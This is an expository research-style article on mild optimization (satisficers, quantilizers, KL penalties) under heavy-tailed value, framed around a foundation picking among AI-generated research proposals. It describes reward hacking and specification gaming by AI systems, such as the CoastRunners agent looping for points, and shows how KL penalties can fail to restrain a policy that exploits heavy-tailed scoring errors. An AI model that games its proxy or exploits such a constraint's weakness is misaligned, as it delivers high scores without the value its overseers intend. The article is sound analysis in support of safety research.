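# Mild optimization when the true value of outputs is heavy-tailed

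## Mild optimization and heavy-tailed value

Mild optimization means choosing an option that scores well while deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring one. AI safety researchers developed the idea for systems that search through very many possible outputs using a score that only approximates what people want. An output can reach the top of the ranking because of a flaw in the score, and a system that optimizes mildly is less likely to choose such an output. But the best outputs should also be near the top, so the system may miss them. How much value it loses depends on how value is distributed. If the value of outputs is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that a handful of them can account for most of the total, stopping short of the best may forfeit most of the value the system could have produced.

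Suppose a foundation asks an AI system for research proposals and has money to fund one. The system writes 10,000, and a scoring model ranks them. Nearly all would lead to modest, useful papers. Five would lead to discoveries worth more than the other 9,995 projects together, and nobody knows beforehand which five.

A project's true value, V, is its worth to the people the foundation serves. The foundation cannot observe V until the work is done, so it relies on a proxy, U, which here is the score. The difference between them is the error, X, so that U = V + X. A proposal can score highly because of V or because of X. Scoring highly because of X, for instance because the scoring model overrates confident prose, is proxy exploitation. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects examples from machine learning. A system that learned to play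 the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points circled endlessly to hit a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high velocity.

### Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it, and notes that attempts to formalize the law mathematically are recent.

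*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can go wrong. Two involve somebody tampering with the measure or with the causes behind it. The other two, called regressional and extremal, require only selection by an imperfect score.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for random error. If the score equals true value V plus noise X, the top proposal probably has both a high V and a high X. In the simplest case, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a project that scores four points above average has an expected true value only two points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless. In this simple case, expected true value still rises with the score, so the top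 proposal remains the best bet, although it will probably be worth less than its score suggests.

A Bayesian estimate, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) recommend in *Embedded Agency*, can often correct for the disappointment too, by pulling each score back towards what is typical. In their example, true values have a variance of one, and the score is wrong by exactly ten, upwards or downwards with equal probability. True values almost never fall as far as ten units from the average, so the direction of the error is clear and the estimate can remove nearly all of it. But the method requires trustworthy assumptions about how V and X behave, and the computation is often infeasible.

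Extremal Goodhart is worse because the options with extreme scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relation between measured speed and storm damage holds on ordinary days but changes at the speeds that matter. A scoring model trained on ordinary grant proposals has the same problem when it is used to score the strangest of 10,000 machine-written ones. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference between the two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and point out that a proxy that breaks down under strong optimization may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization.

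This problem occurs in current language models. A common way to improve their answers is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the method as vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, because a larger N produces more atypical ones. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that for a broad class of such methods, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, a pattern already familiar from practice.

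Mild optimization is mainly a response to the extremal problem. Against well-behaved random noise alone there would be little reason to hold back.

### Satisficers, quantilizers and penalties

The oldest mild optimizer is the satisficer, which accepts any option whose score passes a set threshold. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published by the economist Herbert Simon in 1955, introduced the idea with the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and he had more than one answer. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. And if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a simple division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory loses little. This second answer works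 for a person with one house to sell, but when value is heavy-tailed it works badly for a foundation to which a discovery that saves a thousand times as many lives is worth a thousand times as much.

Simon's motive also differed from the one in AI safety. He wanted a theory for choosers with limited knowledge and computing power. He estimated that looking eight moves ahead for each side in chess means considering some 10^24 legal variations, while a player who only seeks a clearly won position can get by with fewer than a hundred. He did not suspect that the payoff itself was wrong. A threshold gives little protection to a chooser who does suspect this, because the worst exploit passes it as easily as a genuinely good project does.

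The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), deals with this by picking at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. The base distribution is a trusted spread of ordinary outputs, such as the actions a human would plausibly take. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the work, gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making people die sooner of something else. A flawed proxy might rank that plan highly, but humans hardly ever attempt anything like it, so the plan has a tiny share of the base distribution and keeps a small share after the selection.

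Suppose the foundation's 10,000 proposals are a sample from a model that imitates human scientists, and q is 1%. The quantilizer then funds one of the hundred top-scoring proposals, chosen at random with equal probability. Carey explains that at q = 1 the quantilizer purely imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer over whatever that distribution contains. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and Taylor used this bound to derive a limit on expected harm. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected any of the apples. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to decide on an acceptable level of risk.

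The third method is the one in wide use. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a reward model, r, to predict the picks. They then trained the language model to write text that r scored highly, and subtracted a charge for drifting away from the original model:

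reward after penalty = r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Here y is a piece of text, ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, π(y) is its probability under the model being trained, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the trained model's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The divergence is zero when the models agree and grows as the trained model concentrates on text the original would rarely have written. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, gave several reasons for it, including the extremal worry, since the penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the range where r is valid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as typical of the method.

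A high enough score can make any output likely under a KL penalty, however improbable it was originally. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a ten-point advantage in score multiplies the ratio of one output's probability to another's by about 22,000. A quantilizer with q at 1%, by contrast, can never raise an output's probability more than a hundredfold. The penalty's greater freedom helps when a rare discovery is scored accurately, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail altogether when enormous scores come from error.

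### Heights and fortunes

How much mild optimization gives up depends on how much better the best outputs are than the merely good ones. Human height is the standard example of a quantity without extreme outliers. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* cites record heights of 272 cm and 57 cm for adult men, a ratio of 4.8. Among American towns and cities, the largest, New York, has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest, a Virginia town of 52 people. Wealth also has extreme outliers. In the 2003 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, Bill Gates had $46 billion, while the threshold for Newman's analysis was $600 million.

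Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the difference between normal and heavy-tailed distributions with height and wealth. If the heights of two randomly chosen people add up to 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. If two people together own $36 million, most likely one owns nearly all of it and the other has something like $1,000. Under a normal distribution, two separate results three standard deviations above average have a joint chance of about 1.8 in a million, while a single result six standard deviations above average has a chance of about one in a billion. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the single extreme result is more likely than the two moderately extreme ones. So if the value of research projects is distributed like wealth, a very valuable pair most likely consists of one discovery and one project of little value, rather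 than the two very good projects we would expect if value were distributed like height.

Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if it produces extreme values more often than any exponential distribution would allow. The Pareto distribution is the simplest case. Above some minimum m,

P(V > x) = (m / x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling a threshold halves the number of projects that exceed it when a = 1, and cuts that number to an eighth when a = 3. The mean is m · a/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. When the mean is infinite, any actual batch of projects still has a finite average, but, as Newman explains, that average never stabilizes as the batch grows, because sooner or later a new project will dwarf all the earlier ones.

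Newman and many others quote the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, while Taleb quotes the tail index, a. Newman and Taleb both call their number α, so readers comparing sources should check which exponent is meant. Newman's figure of 2.09 for the net worth of the richest Americans is a tail index of 1.09, which means that about one fortune in 150 is more than 100 times the minimum. Mistaking 2.09 for the tail index would give one in 15,000.

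Newman calculates that at a tail index of 1.1, the richest 20% hold about 86% of all wealth, and his formula gives the top 1% about two thirds. These shares apply to a very large population. A single batch of 10,000 will often look less unequal because the rarest and largest cases are missing from it. The benefit of searching more candidates also depends on the distribution. According to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the largest of N draws grows roughly as the square root of log N for a normal distribution and as N^(1/a) for a Pareto with tail index a. Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 therefore multiplies the largest value, measured from the average, by about 1.4 in the normal case and about 66 in the Pareto case with a = 1.1.

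Skewed data can be lognormal rather than Pareto, meaning that their logarithm follows a normal distribution. Newman thinks the abundance of North American bird species is probably an example. A lognormal is heavy-tailed by the definition above but always has a finite mean. Taleb warns that it can look thin-tailed when its variance is low and behave like a very heavy-tailed distribution when its variance is high, so finding that data are lognormal does not rule out extreme values.

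### The dilemma

Among 10,000 men with an average height of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest hundred are on average only about 4% shorter than the tallest man. If the values of projects were distributed like heights, the foundation could pick at random from its top hundred, lose very little value and be far less exposed to errors in the highest score. But five of its projects are worth more than all the others combined, and even if the score were flawless, a random pick from the top hundred would be one of those five only one time in twenty.

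The difficulty is that the score is imperfect. A proposal for a great discovery can look like a proposal that exploits an error in the scoring model, because both are unusual and both may score far above anything in the model's training data. A trusted distribution of ordinary proposals contains few of either. Limiting optimization enough to make exploits unlikely will therefore tend to make great discoveries unlikely too, unless the foundation has another way to tell them apart.

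Too much caution measurably worsens results even where no output can be thousands of times better than another. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests selection among 75 candidates for models that control robots. Without selection, 43.8% of runs completed the task safely. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates added eight or nine percentage points at good settings, but spreading it too widely lost most of that gain. Concentrating too heavily on the highest scores favored candidates whose scores were overestimated. Each run either succeeds safely or does not, so excessive caution can lose at most one success per run. A foundation that passes over one of its five discoveries loses far more, and one that funds a well-disguised exploit may lose more still. Whether excessive caution or excessive optimization is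 the greater danger depends on the tails of both the error and the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the error's tail determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or actually harmful.

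## How much value each mild optimizer gives up

A proxy with no error gives no reason to optimize mildly, so it is the cleanest setting for measuring how much value mild optimization gives up. Let the proxy U equal the true value V, and let V follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, so that P(V > x) = x^(-a) for x ≥ 1.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q accepts only outputs above some cutoff t. A fraction t^(-a) of all outputs lies above t, so the cutoff is q^(-1/a). The part of a Pareto distribution above any cutoff is itself a Pareto distribution, with the same tail index and the cutoff as its minimum. Its mean is therefore a/(a − 1) times the cutoff:

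expected value of the pick = (a / (a − 1)) · q^(-1/a)

Multiplying this by q gives what the top fraction contributes to the overall mean. Dividing by the overall mean, a/(a − 1), gives its share of all value:

share held by the top fraction q = q^(1 − 1/a)

Both formulas require a tail index above 1. A reasonable working value is 1.3, which gives a lighter tail than the 1.09 that Newman's figures imply for American fortunes. The tail is also lighter than in the foundation's batch, where five proposals in 10,000 hold more than half the value. At an index of 1.3, the top five in 10,000 hold about 17%, and it would take an index of about 1.1 for them to hold more than half.

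By contrast, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 falls just outside the definition of heavy-tailed. Its cutoff for the top fraction q is log(1/q), and the average output above any cutoff exceeds that cutoff by exactly 1.

| Pick at random from | Mean value, Pareto (a = 1.3) | Share of all value | Mean value, exponential | Share of all value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 4.3 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
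| the top 10% | 25 | 59% | 3.3 | 33% |
| the top 1% | 150 | 35% | 5.6 | 5.6% |
| the top 0.1% | 880 | 20% | 7.9 | 0.8% |

Each tenfold increase in q divides the expected value by 5.9 in the Pareto case, but subtracts only 2.3 from it in the exponential case. A designer who raises q from 0.1% to 1% for safety gives up 83% of the expected value under the Pareto distribution and 29% under the exponential.

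The loss is larger when measured against a full maximizer. The best of 10,000 draws from the Pareto distribution is worth about 4,700 on average, and a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% gets around 3% of that. With the exponential distribution, the best of 10,000 averages 9.8, and the same quantilizer gets 57%. With a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 3, it gets 24%.

A few extraordinary batches pull up that average of 4,700, but they don't account for the whole gap. The median value is about 1,600 for the best of 10,000 and about 59 for a pick from the top 1%, so the quantilizer keeps less than 4% by this measure too.

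### Thresholds, caps and ceilings

A satisficer that draws outputs one at a time and takes the first one worth more than 35 behaves just like the 1% quantilizer, since 35 is the cutoff for the top 1%, so it also averages 150. In general, a satisficer with threshold t overshoots it by t/(a − 1) on average, where a is the tail index. With a tail index of 1.3, that is 3.3 times the threshold. On the exponential distribution, the average overshoot is 1, however high the threshold. Simon's house seller, who asks for $15,000 and expects roughly that, faces a thin-tailed distribution of offers, whereas a satisficer facing a heavy-tailed one sometimes gets far more than its threshold.

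The overshoot depends on the satisficer taking acceptable options in an order unrelated to their value. A satisficer that takes the cheapest acceptable option, or starts with modest proposals and moves to more ambitious ones, may stop just above the threshold and get little more than 35. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated when proposals improve. If a better model makes every proposal ten times as valuable, the quantilizer's average rises to 1,500, but the satisficer's stays at 150 because one proposal in five now passes and the satisficer takes the first that does.

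Capping the score gives up more value. If the score stops rising at 100, a system that maximizes it is indifferent between an output worth 100 and one worth a million, and it will choose a guaranteed 100 over a 99% chance of a million. Only one output in 400 exceeds the cap, but the value above the cap is 19% of the total. With an exponential distribution, a cap exceeded equally often would remove 0.25% of the total value.

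Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic failure they describe, but they also explain why it shouldn't be used automatically. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. (The abstract of Taylor's paper, which MIRI reprinted, uses stock trading to illustrate the opposite worry, that a system too intent on winnings causes a market crash.) Clipping can be harmless where the raw reward was never the real goal. For example, researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

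A quantilizer can make an output at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the model it samples from, but it doesn't cap the output's value. Suppose the model that writes the foundation's proposals comes up with a cure for a major disease once in a million attempts. The 1% quantilizer then funds such a cure at most once in 10,000 tries, whether the cure would save a thousand people or a billion. Lowering q to 0.01% raises this limit to one in a hundred.

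The post *when to use quantilization* recounts a theorem of Taylor's that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score among all strategies that never raise an output's probability by more than a given factor. So if the score matches true value perfectly and the tail index is 1.3, no strategy limited to a hundredfold increase can achieve an expected value above 150.

### What a penalty allows

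A KL penalty sets no ceiling on any single output, and Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about how far a given divergence lets the average score move. If the base distribution is heavy-tailed, then for any target mean, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some distribution within that divergence of the base reaches the target. If the base distribution is light-tailed, bounding the divergence also bounds the mean, and as the divergence shrinks to zero, the mean falls back to that of the base.

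The proof of the first theorem constructs the distribution by choosing a large cutoff t, raising the total probability of outputs above t to c/t, and slightly scaling down the probabilities of the rest so that the total stays at 1. Each output above t is worth at least t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those outputs have become more likely. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so increasing t drives the KL divergence towards zero while the mean still rises by at least about c.

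With a tail index of 1.3, the base distribution yields an output worth more than a million about once in 63 million draws. Raising that frequency to once in 4,300 lifts the overall mean from 4.3 to about 1,000, because such outputs are worth 4.3 million on average. The KL divergence from the base distribution is then 0.002 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), whereas the 1% quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 nats and a mean of 150. If the cutoff is a billion instead of a million, reaching the same mean of 1,000 requires a KL divergence of 2.5 millionths of a nat. On the exponential distribution, a divergence of 0.002 nats can raise the mean by at most 6%.

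Kwa and colleagues present the first theorem as a case where a KL penalty fails to protect. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the original model and score arbitrarily high, yet be worth no more than the original. But the same construction works if true value is heavy-tailed and the score is accurate, and the resulting policy then delivers enormous real value. So a KL penalty does not necessarily limit how much value a policy can gain. The penalty for favoring an output grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while under a Pareto distribution its value grows as a power of its rarity, which eventually outgrows the logarithm.

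The same imbalance appears in real batches, where all values are finite. Going from a random pick among 10,000 proposals to always choosing the best one takes log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. With β, the strength of the penalty, set to 100, the system loses 920 for this change, while the best proposal is typically worth 1,600. The penalized system therefore puts most of its probability on the top proposal much of the time. If values were exponentially distributed, the best of 10,000 would be worth about 10, and the same β would leave the system choosing almost at random. To set β for a chosen amount of restraint, a designer has to know in advance roughly how valuable the best outputs will be, which isn't necessary for setting a quantilizer's q.

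The chi-squared penalty is a stricter charge. If r is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, the chi-squared divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the base distribution, so large increases cost far more than they do under a logarithm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a limit:

gain in mean value ≤ √(chi-squared divergence) × (standard deviation of V)

This cap holds only when the standard deviation is finite, which for a Pareto distribution means a tail index a above 2. At 2 or below, the variance is infinite and there is no cap. Below 2, the construction from the first theorem works again, though it needs rarer outputs than before. Raising the probability of outputs worth more than t to c/t requires a chi-squared divergence of about c² · t^(a − 2), which shrinks as t grows. At a = 1.3, lifting the mean to 1,000 takes a divergence of 3.4 using outputs worth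 over a million, but only about 0.03 using outputs worth over a billion.

The designs are easiest to compare under the same divergence limit. The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99, so the table uses these two values as limits and shows the highest mean value that any policy can reach within each.

| Limit | Exponential | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 1.3 |
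|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the base | 1 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| No output more than 100 times as likely | 5.6 | 7.0 | 150 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 5.9 | 8.8 | no limit |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 7.6 | no limit | no limit |

The choice of method makes little difference for the thin-tailed distribution, where the most permissive method achieves only about a third more value than the quantilizer. As the tail gets heavier, the KL limit stops binding before the chi-squared limit does.

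"No limit" describes policies that are mathematically possible, but training may never find them. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that the model has already produced and that scored well. If the base model produces a million-point output once in 63 million draws, a training run of a few million samples will most likely contain none, so the model won't learn to produce them more often. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in their theorem are one family among many that score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. They think it more likely that score and divergence will both grow without limit than that the divergence will shrink to nothing. Every design here is limited by what its search finds. A one-in-a-million idea turns up in about 1% of batches of 10,000, so even a perfect maximizer that sees only one batch will miss it about 99% of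 the time.

### When larger outcomes count for less

The results above assume that an output worth a thousand times as much counts a thousand times as much, which isn't true for many purposes. Suppose that what matters is a power of value, V^g, with g between 0 and 1. V^g exceeds x exactly when V exceeds x^(1/g), which has probability x^(-a/g), so V^g also follows a Pareto distribution, with tail index a/g. Taking the square root (g = 1/2) doubles the index from 1.3 to 2.6 and cuts the share held by the top 1% from 35% to about 6%. The 1% quantilizer then gets 19% of what the best of 10,000 would bring, up from 3%.

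The logarithm of a Pareto variable follows an exponential distribution, so anyone who values outcomes by their logarithm gets the exponential results above, up to a change of scale, and loses less than half by choosing from the top 1%.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in the eighteenth century to deal with the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses, so the prize has a tail index of 1. Every possible n adds one dollar to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, although few people would pay much to play. With logarithmic utility, a rational gambler pays at most about $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* records two objections. The first is that the logarithm undervalues large sums, since it makes $1,024 worth only ten times as much as $2. The second is that the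 paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. For example, if the prize is 10 to the power 2^n dollars, the expected logarithm is infinite again. Diminishing returns that make the expectation finite for one tail can therefore fail to do so for a heavier one.

Diminishing returns are plausible for an investor's money but not for lives saved, since the ten-thousandth person has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, observe that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people improves the world n times as much as helping one. They add that giving priority to the badly off, or caring about equality, does not automatically bound value either.

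A better reason for a foundation to mark down its largest successes is that somebody else might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. The foundation then deserves credit only for the years by which it brought each discovery forward. If every discovery would have come anyway five years later, and the benefits of each last equally long, all the values shrink by the same factor. The tail index stays at 1.3, and the quantilizer still gives up 97% of what the maximizer would find.

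A mild optimizer gives up less value only if others would make the most valuable discoveries soonest. Suppose the head start is inversely proportional to the square root of a discovery's value, V. Credited value is then proportional to the square root of V, and the top 1% of discoveries hold about 6% of it, as before. Valuable discoveries attract competitors, so the assumption is reasonable for problems that many people are already working on. It is much less reasonable for ideas so strange that nobody else would have tried them, which are among the ideas a mild optimizer is most likely to pass over.

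### Tiny chances of enormous value

The 1% quantilizer never returns an output worth less than 35. The policy with a mean of 1,000 usually returns one worth less than 2, and its whole advantage comes from one output in 4,300, or one in 4.3 million in the version with the cutoff at a billion. Both versions have nearly seven times the quantilizer's expected value, but many people would still choose the quantilizer. Philosophers have argued at length about whether that choice is right.

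Beckstead and Thomas begin with someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

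"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of how to weigh the probability of a prize against its value has one of three awkward features. A reckless theory gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

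The devil's offer is far more generous than a Pareto distribution with a finite mean. At a tail index of 1.3, an output worth ten times as much is 20 times as rare, so seeking larger prizes by chance alone lowers the expected return at each step. With an index below 1, it would raise the expected return. Policies allowed under a KL penalty are closer to the devil's offer, since moving the cutoff outward keeps the mean at 1,000 and lowers the KL penalty.

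In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends the timid view that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that a maximizer will otherwise, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up destitute. He also argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for long shots to average out.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for the other side, using a choice between two ways to give $2,000 to charity. The money can buy malaria nets that will certainly save one life, or it can fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, favours the research however small the chance. Wilkinson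 grants that this sounds absurd but distrusts the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

He replies that the argument that we live only once suits decisions about one's own life better than decisions about the world. How well the world goes depends on many choices by many agents, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. How strong this reply is depends on each long shot's chance of success. Ten thousand uses of the policy that succeeds once in 4,300 outputs have a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with about 0.2% for the policy that succeeds once in 4.3 million.

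Timid theories have problems of their own, and Beckstead and Thomas describe several. For example, a timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. But suppose we start with the 10% plan and change it so that 99% of its successes save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. This is surely an improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand steps the smaller number is zero, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. Since every step was an improvement, the final plan must be better than the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

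The orthodox way to be timid is to bound utility, which limits a person's preferences in the way a capped score limits an AI system. Barrett (2024) rejects fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation* but considers bounded utility a poor way to avoid it. If the world already has enough happy lives to put utility near the bound, a nearly certain chance of adding 10^60 more can count for less than a 10^-18 chance of adding one life to an almost empty world.

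A rule that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore every outcome in a continuous distribution, because each exact outcome has probability zero. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to keep, and that one kind of procedure leads back to fanatical verdicts. Beckstead and Thomas describe a neater version, tail discounting, which uses the most extreme small fraction of outcomes at each end of a distribution only to break ties. They reject that too, but it is precise enough to apply.

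Suppose the sliver is one in a million. At a tail index of 1.3, tail discounting reduces the expected value of any quantilizer by about 4%, whatever its q. It reduces the advantage of the policy that succeeds once in 4,300 outputs by roughly 30%, and eliminates the advantage of the one that succeeds once in 4.3 million. The philosophical dispute therefore matters little for a quantilizer unless the tail is very heavy, as at an index of 1.1, where the quantilizer's loss is 28%.

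Barrett raises a further complication for cases where someone else might make the same discovery. Suppose a research grant has a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives, and there is a 1% chance that those lives will come about without it. The outcome is no longer improbable, so tail discounting no longer excludes it, and the grant looks worthwhile although it will almost certainly change nothing. To avoid this, Barrett prefers to discount small probabilities of making a difference. A foundation would then consider how likely its own money is to matter, and the chance that others will make the breakthrough anyway would not strengthen the case for an improbable grant.

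The argument is not settled. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not run in circles, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. Barrett replies that the more general arguments of this kind create nearly identical problems for fanatics.

Expected value alone can't rank options when the distribution of their value has no defined mean. *When to use quantilization* dismisses a base distribution with an infinite mean as "a really pathological situation". But Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that our evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports a distribution of roughly that kind, such as the Cauchy, which has a tail index of 1 in both directions and no defined mean.

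Quantilizers can still be ranked without it. With a perfect proxy, lowering q never reduces the chance of exceeding any given level of value, so the quantilizer with the lower q is at least as good under a principle called stochastic dominance. Wilkinson adopts this principle because it is so weak that even risk-averse choosers can accept it. Timid and reckless foundations would therefore agree that the top 0.1% is a better pool than the top 1%, and disagree only about how much better.

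## When a high score means high value and when it means a large error

Choosing outputs more strictly by score always helps if the score is perfect. But if the score includes an error X, an extreme score can come from either that error or the true value V, depending mostly on which has the heavier tail.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimation errors average zero, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85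 but gets zero. The shortfall is smaller when the alternatives' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often reflects a higher true value. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) changed the figures for this case but not the pattern.

The curse gets worse with more options, and much worse with heavier-tailed errors. If 10,000 proposals are all worthless and their scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the top score averages 3.9. If the errors instead follow the Pareto distribution used above for true value, with a tail index of 1.3, the top score averages about 4,700.

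Smith and Winkler propose the kind of Bayesian adjustment that Demski and Garrabrant also recommend, and describe it as "disciplined skepticism". According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the alternatives themselves to estimate how much true values vary. This works for the typical spread but less well for the tails, because any one batch of alternatives contains few extreme cases.

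With normal errors of equal spread, the top scorer remains the best choice after the adjustment. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves when this holds for errors that are independent of true value. A higher score never means a lower expected value, whatever the distribution of V, exactly when the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and exponential errors have log-concave densities, but heavy-tailed errors never do. With a heavy-tailed error, the adjustment can therefore rank a moderately high score above the highest one.

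### Whether to believe an extreme score

Suppose one proposal in ten is good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a proposal with a particular score is good:

| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 33% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Two-sided exponential, scale 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
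| Student's t, tail index 3 | 25% | 14% | 10% |

To score 10, a worthless proposal needs an error of 10, while a good one needs an error of 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is very strong evidence that the proposal is good. Under the exponential distribution, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score. Under Student's t, it is 1.5 times as likely at a score of 10 and 1.04 times as likely at a score of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the proposal is good.

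Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true values that have a maximum. As the score rises, expected true value approaches that maximum if the error is normal, levels off below it if the error is exponential, and returns to the overall average if the error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved the exponential case for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error in that case averages 0.2, expected true value levels off at 0.81, no matter how strict the selection is.

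Bayesian statisticians treat this as a problem of outliers. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy-tailed distributions to handle outliers to de Finetti in 1961, and a formal theory to Dawid in 1973, Hill in 1974 and O'Hagan in 1979. The theory covers cases where two sources of information disagree, such as a surprising measurement and prior knowledge of what is normal. According to *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015), heavy-tailed models usually resolve the conflict in favour of the source with the lightest tails.

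The distribution of true value, V, implies that most projects the foundation considers are worth little, and the distribution of the score's error, X, implies that the score is seldom far off. If V is heavy-tailed and X is not, a huge score is credible, because it is more likely to come from a great project than from a huge error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, the foundation should disregard a huge score.

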